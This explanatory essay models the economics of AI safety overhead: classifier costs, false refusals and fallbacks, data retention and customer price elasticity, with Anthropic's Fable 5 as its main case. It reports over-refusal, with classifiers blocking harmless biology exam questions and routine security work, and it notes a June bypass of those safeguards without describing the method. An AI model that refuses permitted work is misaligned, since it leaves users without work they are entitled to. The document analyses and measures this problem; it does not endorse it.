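# How much safety overhead a frontier AI lab can charge before customers switch

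## What is safety overhead, and who pays for it?

Safety overhead is the burden that a safeguard on an AI model places on the customer who uses the model or the lab that sells it. It includes added expense, waiting time, refused or weakened answers, forbidden uses, and reduced control over data. Frontier labs, which build the strongest models on sale, add safeguards because a model that can find a flaw in a company's software can also help a criminal exploit it. How much overhead a lab can impose before customers buy elsewhere depends on prices and competition, and this limits how much safety a lab can afford to adopt on its own.

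Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, the model family of the AI lab Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Suppose each email takes 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Tokens are the small pieces of text that suppliers use to measure usage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest model on general sale, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a bank with Barclays' volume would pay $960 a day for input and $1,440 for output, or $2,400 in total.

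Now a rival offers a weaker model that handles most of the emails acceptably for a tenth of that. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own or rented machines. The discount is realistic, because *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found open-weight models about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. If the bank runs the model itself, no outside company screens or stores its requests. With the frontier model, a screening system sometimes hands a harmless request to a weaker model, and by default the supplier keeps a copy of the bank's prompts for at least 30 days.

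That copy may trouble the bank more than the $2,160 a day. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that banks fear the proprietary knowledge they share with AI developers could help train future competitors. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data it retains for safety, but the bank has to trust it to keep that promise. Money matters too. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

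Suppose safeguards add 10 percent to the bank's bill, or spoil one answer in a hundred. A bank that has already turned down a 90 percent discount will probably not accept it just because its bill rises by 10 percent. But it might well move to a second frontier lab with a similar model, a similar price and lighter safeguards.

### The forms of overhead

AI researchers have long called part of safety overhead an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an internet forum about AI and reasoning, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. Aligned means roughly that the system does what its makers intend. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when ChatGPT was new, separates lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Safety overhead also includes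 measures such as identity checks and data-retention rules, which burden the buyer without making the model any worse.

| Form of overhead | Example | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for screening | A classifier, a separate model that looks for dangerous content, runs on every request | The lab |
| Delay | An answer waits until the check has finished | Every customer, and most of all those with people waiting |
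| False refusals and fallbacks | A vaccine researcher's harmless question goes to a weaker model | Some customers, mainly in biology, chemistry and computer security |
| Barred uses | The supplier's terms forbid a surveillance product that the law allows | The customers who wanted that use, and the lab that loses the sale |
| Identity checks | A security team must show who it is before the lab lifts a restriction | The customers who apply, and the lab's reviewers |
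| Data retention | The supplier stores prompts and answers for a month | Every customer on paper; in practice those with secrets or legal duties |
| Later release | Selected partners get a new model months before the public | The lab, which forgoes sales, and every customer left waiting |

Fallbacks have partly replaced outright refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. If a classifier flags a request, the request falls back to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user. Anthropic tuned the system to be cautious, and at launch it let most biology and chemistry requests fall back. This would hardly affect the bank in the example, but a drug company lost access to the stronger model for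 much of the work it had wanted it for.

The hand-over happens automatically in most of Anthropic's own apps, but a software firm that has built the model into its own product must set it up. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, tells such firms to plan for new refusal handling, fallback options and new billing rules. This work takes engineering time even if no classifier ever flags one of the firm's requests.

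Identity checks are the usual remedy for customers whom the classifiers affect most. Security teams and life-science researchers can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes and, if they pass, work under adjusted safeguards. They take on paperwork and a wait in exchange for fewer blocked requests later. Delaying a model's release affects more customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It put Fable 5 on general sale two months later, once it judged the safeguards strong enough.

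The retention rule exists because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains. Checking one request at a time will miss it. The rule conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term that many regulated firms rely on, under which the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

Whoever first pays a cost can often pass it on. A lab that pays for screening can raise its token price, so that every customer pays for a danger that comes from a few. It can also limit the cost to the dangerous requests. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, argues that the standard worry about rivals undercutting labs with expensive safety measures assumes a cost on every action the model takes. If a safe treatment costs ten times the normal amount, applying it to every request raises average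 cost by 900 percent, while applying it to one request in a hundred raises it by 9 percent. But the lab then needs a cheap check on every request to find the ones to treat, and customers whose ordinary work looks dangerous bear a much larger burden than the average suggests.

A few of these burdens already have a rough price. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the money, and it charges 1.1 times the normal rate when a customer's work must run inside the United States. These are asking prices and don't show how many customers pay them, but they suggest roughly what speed, or a say in where data goes, might be worth to a business. Anthropic also treats safeguards as part of its product. Its announcement of Fable 5.1, an upgrade released in September 2026, combined lower costs for some users, adjusted safety interventions and added privacy protections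 for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### How models reach customers

Most business use runs through an API, the interface through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model and receives answers. The firm pays by use. Suppliers usually charge separately for the prompt, the answer, any intermediate reasoning the model produces, and stored text that the firm sends repeatedly, which costs least. Demirer and colleagues describe this as renting intelligence on demand, since the firm trains nothing and can scale its use up or down. In the first half of 2026, business customers on pay-by-use terms provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, $13.1 billion out of $16.28 billion, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing (reported in Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's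 on the hook for billions in compute*).

A firm can buy API access from the lab or from a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude alongside their other computing services, and a bank that already keeps its data with one of them may prefer a single contract. Anthropic states that the rules for its strongest models apply on every platform that offers them, so a buyer cannot avoid the retention rule by ordering the same model through Amazon.

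The other main channel is subscriptions, which labs sell to individuals and office staff for a fixed fee per person. Subscribers don't pay per request, so the lab covers the cost of extra computing for safety by tightening usage limits, raising the fee, or accepting less profit.

In late 2026 a few closed labs sell at the frontier, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A closed lab keeps its model's parameters private, so it decides who may serve the model and on what terms. The best open-weight models are some months behind, and their makers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In December 2025 Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open-weight models and 10 of closed ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through one interface. Any company with enough processors can host an open-weight model, and 14 such models had at least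 ten hosts each. The hosts compete on price, speed and data policy. If one host adds a screening step that customers dislike, they can get the identical model from another host, an option that a closed lab's customers don't have.

### Measuring how customers respond

Economists measure how buyers react to a product's price with its own-price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. (The number is technically negative, but the minus sign is commonly dropped.) Suppose a lab sells 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, for revenue of $1 million. It raises the price by 10 percent, to $11, and sales fall by 15 percent, to 85 billion. The elasticity is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5, and revenue drops to $935,000. If sales had fallen by only 5 percent, the elasticity would have been 0.5 and revenue would have risen to $1,045,000. In general, a small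 price rise reduces revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and increases it if the elasticity is below 1.

Cross-price elasticity is the percentage by which one product's sales rise when the price of another rises by one percent. If a rival's sales go from 50 billion tokens to 52 billion after the lab's 10 percent price increase, a gain of 4 percent, the cross-price elasticity is 0.4. This rival picked up only 2 billion of the 15 billion tokens in lost sales. The other 13 billion went to other suppliers or to the lab's own cheaper models, or disappeared because customers shortened their prompts and dropped marginal work. Own-price elasticity measures the size of the loss but not where the lost sales went.

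Price elasticity also depends on how broadly one defines the product. Buyers can easily give up one model if its maker sells a nearly identical one. Leaving the maker is harder, and giving up AI models altogether is harder still, so the same customers will look very price-sensitive in figures for a single model and rather insensitive in figures for AI models as a whole.

Switching cost is the money, work and risk involved in changing supplier. For the bank it includes rewriting and retesting its prompts, a fresh security review and the chance that something breaks. If that comes to $200,000, moving to the open-weight model, which saves $2,160 a day, pays off in about three months. Moving to a second frontier lab that matches the first but without the first's 10 percent overhead saves $240 a day and takes 833 days to pay off. Anthropic released three successive Fable models between June and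 November 2026, so few buyers would plan on a comparison holding for more than two years.

With a switching cost of $10,000, the same move pays off in six weeks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike assumed something closer to this figure. He wrote that switching costs for API models are particularly low, and that even a 10 percent performance tax might therefore be prohibitive in a competitive market. Herrera and Kahn reported that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change that by offering cheaper tokens to firms that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Because contracts do little to hold customers back, whether the bank's true switching cost is nearer $10,000 or $200,000 depends mostly on engineering and internal approvals.

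Multihoming means using models from several suppliers at once. It makes switching easier, because a firm that already has a second supplier connected and approved can shift work there in an afternoon. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make switching easier still. Published figures on multihoming may use a broader definition. Demirer and colleagues count a firm as multihoming when it uses more than one model, even if a single lab made them all.

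Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of serving the request. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and had $16.28 billion in revenue. Those figures imply a margin of about 85 percent, which excludes the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent over the same months on computing for research and future models. A lab with a wide margin has room to absorb the cost of screening without raising its price. But each lost customer is also expensive, since most of what that customer paid was margin.

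### Three things "switching" can mean

A customer unhappy with a safeguard can leave the lab altogether. The lab then loses all of that customer's revenue, and any protection its safeguards gave ends for that customer's work unless the new supplier has its own safeguards.

A customer can also stay with the lab and move to a cheaper model. Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5, which is cheaper than Fable, for most everyday coding and office work. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line on OpenRouter took their demand mainly from older Sonnet models, so movement within one supplier's range is common. The lab keeps the customer but loses part of the revenue. Safety may not suffer, since the customer ends up on a model with less dangerous abilities. Customers eligible for ZDR can keep it on Anthropic's earlier models, so switching to one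 can also free them from the retention rule.

The last possibility is that a customer keeps the supplier but sends some tasks elsewhere. A security firm might keep using a frontier lab's model to write reports, and move the work that classifiers keep blocking to an open-weight model on its own machines. The lab's customer count would stay the same, and its total sales might barely change. But the tasks that leave are the ones the safeguard was built to catch, legitimate or not, and the lab can no longer see or screen them.

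## How does price sensitivity translate into a limit on overhead?

A lab that adds a costly safeguard can pay for it out of its margin or raise its price to cover it. Both choices reduce gross profit, the money left after the cost of serving requests. A rough estimate of the reduction requires three numbers: the safeguard's cost as a fraction of the price (s), the gross margin (m) and the own-price elasticity (e).

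The lab in the earlier example sells 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, for revenue of $1 million. If it spends $4 on computing to serve each million tokens, it keeps the other $6, so its gross margin m is 60 percent and its gross profit is $600,000 a month.

If the lab absorbs the safeguard's cost, the price doesn't change, so sales hold steady. Gross profit per dollar of sales falls from m, the gross margin, to m − s, where s is the safeguard's cost as a share of the price. This reduces gross profit by the fraction s/m. At a gross margin of about 60 percent, a safeguard that costs 1 percent of the price reduces gross profit by about 1.7 percent.

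If the lab passes the full cost on to customers, its price and its cost of serving rise by the same amount, so it still keeps $6 on every million tokens, but it sells fewer tokens. A price rise of s reduces sales by about e × s, and gross profit falls by the same fraction.

The two losses are equal when e = 1/m, which is 1.67 for this lab. The lab loses less by raising the price if customers are less sensitive than that, and by absorbing the cost if they are more sensitive.

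The same equation is the standard condition for a profit-maximising price. When a lab raises its price by 1 percent, it gains about 1 percent of its revenue but loses e percent of its sales, and each lost dollar of sales would have brought in m of gross profit. The gain and the loss cancel when e × m = 1, so a lab at that point gains nothing from a small price change in either direction. Passing on a cost differs from absorbing it only in that the price goes up, so either choice would reduce the lab's profit by about the same amount, at least for a small safeguard.

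Anthropic's margin of about 85 percent on serving tokens would fit an elasticity of 1.17. Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities "just above one", though they studied a marketplace and a cloud service, not Anthropic's own customers. Companies that host open-weight models earn much less per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared prices for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 with the cost of renting the processors, and found that hosts appeared to charge less than twice the rent. That puts their margin below 50 percent, which implies an elasticity above 2 if they price to maximize profit.

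### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard adds 24 percent to the lab's computing. Computing is 40 percent of the price, so s is 24 percent of 40 percent, or 9.6 percent. A safeguard that adds only 1 percent to computing has an s of 0.4 percent. These numbers are illustrative, although labs have published screening overheads close to both 24 percent and 1 percent. The table gives the fall in gross profit.

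| What the lab does | Safeguard adds 24% to computing | Safeguard adds 1% to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the cost | 16% | 0.7% |
| Passes it on, e = 1.1 | 11% | 0.4% |
| Passes it on, e = 1.9 | 18% | 0.8% |

If the lab absorbs the cost of the heavier safeguard, its monthly gross profit falls from $600,000 to $504,000. Passing the cost on to customers leaves about $537,000 at the lower elasticity and $491,000 at the higher one.

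The rule of thumb slightly overstates the larger losses, because elasticity describes small changes and a 9.6 percent price rise is not that small. If elasticity stays constant over the whole price rise, the lab loses 9.6 percent of gross profit at an elasticity of 1.1 and 16 percent at 1.9. At 1.9, the lab loses the same amount of gross profit whether it absorbs the cost or passes it on.

The formulas also convert an acceptable loss of profit into a limit on overhead. Suppose the lab is willing to give up 5 percent of its gross profit for a safeguard. If it absorbs the cost, it can spend 5 percent of its 60 percent gross margin, or 3 percent of the price, which buys 7.5 percent more computing. If it passes the cost on, the limit is 5 percent divided by the elasticity, e, which gives 4.5 percent of the price at an elasticity of 1.1 and 2.6 percent at 1.9.

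A wide gross margin makes safety overhead much easier to absorb. For Anthropic, 24 percent more computing on customers' requests in the first half of 2026 would have cost $576 million, or about 4 percent of gross profit. But gross profit also has to pay for research and staff. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $693 million for those six months. Another $576 million would have increased that loss by 83 percent. A lab that depends on investors to fund its research may worry more about the operating loss than about 4 percent of gross profit.

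The same safeguard is far more expensive for a company that hosts open-weight models. At a gross margin of 50 percent, computing is half the price, so s is 12 percent of the price and absorbing it takes 24 percent of gross profit. The company can hardly pass the cost on, because its customers can easily change hosts.

### Burdens without a price tag

Refusals, retention rules and identity checks don't appear on the bill, but one can express their burden on a customer as h, the price rise that would bother that customer just as much. Among customers with the same h, the burden reduces sales and gross profit by about e × h. A safeguard that costs money and annoys customers therefore reduces gross profit by s/m + e × h if the lab absorbs the money cost, and by e × (s + h) if it passes that cost on.

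However, h differs greatly between customers, even for the same safeguard. The bank with 120,000 emails a day pays about 2 cents for each. Suppose a safeguard spoils one answer in a hundred, or 1,200 a day. If the bank's software detects each failure and sends the email to another model at the same price, the failures cost $24 a day and h is 1 percent. If an employee who costs $40 an hour has to spend three minutes on each one, the failures cost $2,400 a day, as much as the bank pays for the model, and h is 100 percent.

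Delay works in a similar way. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models buyers who differ in how much they will pay, how much work they have and how much they mind waiting. A half-second check makes no difference to a company that processes documents overnight, but it may be intolerable to one whose voice assistant is talking to a caller.

For a retention rule, h can be unlimited for some customers. An app developer whose prompts contain nothing secret might set h near zero, but a law firm whose clients forbid outside copies of their files can't accept the rule at any discount.

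An average hides customers like the law firm. Suppose a lab has 100 customers who spend the same amount, and a new rule has an h of 0.5 percent for 97 of them and is prohibitive for the other three. At an elasticity of 1.1, the 97 reduce their purchases by about half a percent. The other three leave, which removes 3 percent of sales. Although a survey would correctly find that almost none of the customers minded the rule, the lab loses 3.5 percent of its sales, and about 85 percent of that loss comes from the three who left.

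Counting customers is even more misleading when they differ in size. Rijo reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and that about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million. Losing one of those 250 would barely change the customer count, even though that customer had brought in more than $10 million.

Growth makes such losses even harder to see. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, was about 900 percent in September 2026. If a safeguard had driven away customers who would have made up 3 percent of that revenue, the figure would have been 873 percent, still too high for anyone to suspect the loss.

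A better approach is to estimate the whole spread of h. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, has estimated demand for language models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in how much users value each of a model's attributes. The same method could in principle treat refusals or retention as attributes, if there were data on customers who faced different rules.

### Which customers set the limit

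The economist Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopoly choosing both price and quality sets quality to suit its marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. The same reasoning applies to any lab with some control over its price, so even a lab that knew every customer's h would not simply take the average.

Let x be the quality of the model, which goes down when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. Let P(q, x) be the highest price at which the lab can sell q tokens of that quality, and c(x) the cost of serving one token. For a given q, the lab's profit is

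q × [P(q, x) − c(x)].

The lab gains from better quality as long as an improvement raises P by more than it raises c. But P is the price that the buyer of the last token will pay. Loyal customers might pay far more for the same improvement, but the lab doesn't take this into account because they are buying anyway. To maximize the total benefit to itself and its customers, the lab would have to use the average value of the improvement across all q tokens. Spence pointed out that market prices don't reveal this average, so it is hard for a regulator to measure.

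Suppose 80 of a lab's 100 customers are loyal and 20 are close to leaving. A safeguard has an h of 1 percent for the loyal customers and 15 percent for the others, so the average is 3.8 percent. To keep all 100 at a single price, the lab would have to cut that price by 15 percent. It will probably weaken the safeguard instead, even though most customers hardly mind it.

If we swap the numbers, so that the loyal customers have an h of 15 percent and those close to leaving have an h of 1 percent, the average burden is much heavier, at 12.2 percent, but a 1 percent price cut is enough to keep everyone. The lab can therefore impose a lot of overhead on customers who have nowhere else to go, and the burden won't show up in its sales figures.

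Spence's reasoning applies equally to safeguards that customers want. If loyal banks value careful screening and the start-ups that might leave do not, the lab will screen less than its customers as a whole would like.

A seller can avoid part of this problem by offering several versions. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses a seller who offers a range of qualities at different prices and lets each buyer choose. Labs already sell speed and capability this way. They can't do quite the same with safeguards, because criminals would also choose the version without screening, so labs check a customer's identity before loosening the safeguards that cause false refusals.

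### One lab alone, or all of them together

The value of e depends heavily on what rivals do. In the earlier example, a lab that raised its price by 10 percent lost 15 billion of its 100 billion tokens, an elasticity of 1.5. Suppose 10 billion of those went to other frontier labs with similar models, and the other 5 billion went to cheap models or were no longer bought at all. If the other frontier labs also raise their prices by 10 percent, the customers who buy those 10 billion tokens have little reason to switch. The lab then loses about 5 billion tokens, and the elasticity drops to 0.5.

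The same applies to h. If only one lab keeps prompts for a month, a customer who objects can switch to a similar model from another lab, but if every frontier lab does it, the customer has to accept it, use a weaker model or go without one.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) used marketplace data to estimate an average elasticity of 0.78 for one supplier's models in one tier, such as its flagship models. The paper did not estimate what would happen if all closed models became more expensive together, but its published coefficients imply an elasticity of roughly 0.13, about a sixth as large. In this type of demand model, that elasticity is the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the share of the market that closed models don't hold, about 61 percent.

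With these figures, a supplier that raised the price of one tier by 9.6 percent to pay for a safeguard would lose about 7.5 percent of that tier's sales. If every closed lab did the same at once, they would lose about 1.2 percent. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because Lisk had to assume how much demand lies outside the marketplace, and the 61 percent depends on that assumption.

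The gap probably also varies from model to model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly took demand from competitors while others mainly attracted new users. A lab has more to gain from rivals adopting the same safeguard when its model has close substitutes than when its model does something no other can, because in the second case few customers would have gone to a rival anyway.

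### Limits of the model

Lisk's elasticity of 0.78 does not fit the pricing rule. The margin m can't exceed 100 percent, so 1/m, the elasticity for a firm that maximises its current profit, must be at least 1. When elasticity is below 1, raising the price increases revenue, and serving fewer tokens reduces computing costs. At an elasticity of 0.78, a 10 percent price rise would increase the example lab's gross profit from $600,000 to about $645,000. A lab interested only in current profit would keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive.

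So either the estimate is too low or the labs are not maximising current profit. Using other assumptions about the size of the market, Lisk got elasticities of 1.10 and 1.21. Lisk also suggests that labs may keep prices low to attract users, gather data and become part of customers' workflows before the market settles.

A lab that wants to grow may absorb the cost of a safeguard that it could profitably pass on today, because it is reluctant to lose customers. Suppose each dollar of sales today also brings the lab v dollars of profit later, because customers tend to stay and buy more. The best price then satisfies e = 1/(m + v), where e is the price elasticity of demand and m is the margin. With an elasticity of 0.78 and a margin of 60 percent, v is 0.68, so the lab is pricing as though each dollar of sales brings another 68 cents in future profit.

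A lab may also deliberately accept a loss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The calculated cost of a safeguard does not by itself determine whether such a company will adopt it.

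A shortage of computing capacity can change the result more, because the s/m formula assumes that a lab can get more processors at the usual cost. If every processor is already busy, a safeguard that needs 24 percent more computing per request cuts the number of requests the lab can serve by 19 percent. In the worked example, revenue falls to $806,000 while the computing bill stays at $400,000. Gross profit drops by 32 percent, twice the loss in the table.

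The lab could rent more processors at short notice, but these are expensive. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's total computing bill rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. About half of the $9.9 billion bill was for short-term capacity, which the company said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year commitments. Rijo reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The company attributed this mainly to the short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

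A shortage has the opposite effect on burdens that use no computing. If a lab has more demand than it can serve, a customer who leaves over a retention rule frees capacity for someone who is waiting, so the lab loses very little until the shortage ends.

Long contracts delay customers' response. Herrera and Kahn reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, or about four months of revenue at that year's first-half rate. A customer with a minimum spend can't save money by leaving early, so a safeguard it hates may not affect sales until the contract comes up for renewal. If the contract also fixes the token price, the lab has to absorb any new screening cost until then.

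Customers under contract can still change what they buy. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, found that a seller profits most when buyers commit to a budget and divide it among different kinds of tokens, each priced at the cost of serving it. Under such a contract, a safeguard that makes the strongest model more expensive to run uses up the budget sooner. The customer can then move routine work to a cheaper model from the same lab, and the lab's revenue stays the same until the customer sets the next budget.

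## What do safeguards cost to run, and how often do they block legitimate work?

The overheads of 24 percent and 1 percent in the worked example are close to estimates of the extra computing required by two generations of the same safeguard, Anthropic's constitutional classifier. Anthropic trains it on examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. Both generations screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

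### The computing cost of screening

Anthropic's first generation of safeguards used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated, from a sample of queries to the company's chat service, Claude.ai, that this added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

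In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier catches more misuse if it reads the answer together with the prompt, but their first version cost 50 percent more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then cut the running cost by a factor of 5.4, partly by using a newer, more efficient classifier and partly by screening in two stages. A small classifier read all the traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to a larger one.

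Even then, the small classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the computing cost, because it had to read every request. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. They calculated that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

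In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. The whole system costs 3.5 percent as much to run as the previous generation, so if the previous generation added about 24 percent to serving costs, the new one adds about 0.8 percent.

Testers who tried to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, so the saving didn't come from looser screening.

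Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in the background on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and recorded what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05 percent.

The paper compares this rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but that figure counted conversations rather than single requests and came from earlier classifiers. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.073 percent on production traffic for its own version of the previous generation. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, while the computing cost fell by more than 96 percent.

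The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists will probably get a disproportionate share of the remaining refusals.

### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Fable 5's classifiers cover far more than weapons. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. Models had become better at real scientific tasks, and the company was worried that well-resourced groups would use them for dangerous research. Classifiers this broad flag a lot of harmless work, so Anthropic passes flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them.

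According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the API reports a declined request as a successful response with a note that the model refused, and developers can choose to have the request retried automatically on another model. Software that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05 percent in the classifier paper, because a session can contain many requests. If a session has 50 requests and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one fallback is about 5 percent.

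| Safeguard | What Anthropic counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, early 2025 | Extra refusals in 5,000 chat conversations | 0.38% |
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Refused requests | 0.073% |
| New classifiers, December 2025 | Requests that the system would have refused | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |

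Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The decision spared most customers that delay but put people who work in biology at a disadvantage.

### What biologists and security teams lost

A small pseudonymous test from June 2026 gives an idea of how broad the biology block was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable's classifiers blocked 43:

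| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36 percent means little, since it depends on which subjects the tester picked, and 15 questions per subject is a small sample. But the biology result fits Anthropic's account of the launch, and one blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

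The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where each block appeared as an error instead of an answer from Opus. When several AI agents are working together, one such error can stop them all. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, also reported fallbacks in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

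The weaker model was a real loss for biologists. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. The company also reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its in-house protein designers.

The exam questions on computer security all got through, but security teams' practical work often did not. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. He was describing his first impressions and did not give a measured rate.

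The news site CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had described Opus 4.8 as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity. In Fable 5's system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic confirmed that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8. A security firm could still use Fable, the stronger model, to write reports, but it gained almost nothing in its main work.

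The same system card reported that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts about topics such as usage policy and user wellbeing, so most of the burden seems to come from the classifiers. This is good for customers because a lab can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the main model. However, an over-refusal benchmark can miss most of the problem if it tests a model without its classifiers.

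Ordinary benchmarks can measure some of the performance lost to safeguards if the lab leaves them on during testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for both versions of the next model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8 percent because weaker models completed the tasks that its classifiers flagged. Some of the gap may be chance, but taken at face value, it means Fable 5.1 missed about one in twelve of the tasks it would have completed without the stricter safeguards.

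OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 percent on the same test, so a buyer who went by this benchmark would still have picked Fable. But the scores reflect both ability and safeguards, and none of these figures shows whether Anthropic blocks more legitimate work than other labs do. Repeating the 120 exam questions on each lab's live product would be a cheap first test.

### How the safeguards changed after launch

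Anthropic first made Fable 5's safeguards stricter. In June, after someone found a way around them, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

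In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Doctors and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

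A month later, when it announced Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the 85 percent reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, so a drug company may have noticed hardly any improvement.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Writing code to exploit them still triggered a fallback, as did penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's systems with permission to find weak points.

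A customer could also avoid many of the blocks by choosing a less capable model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 has no fallbacks for biology or chemistry questions and fewer than Fable 5 for security questions. But Opus 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attached document can trigger a fallback even when the question is harmless.

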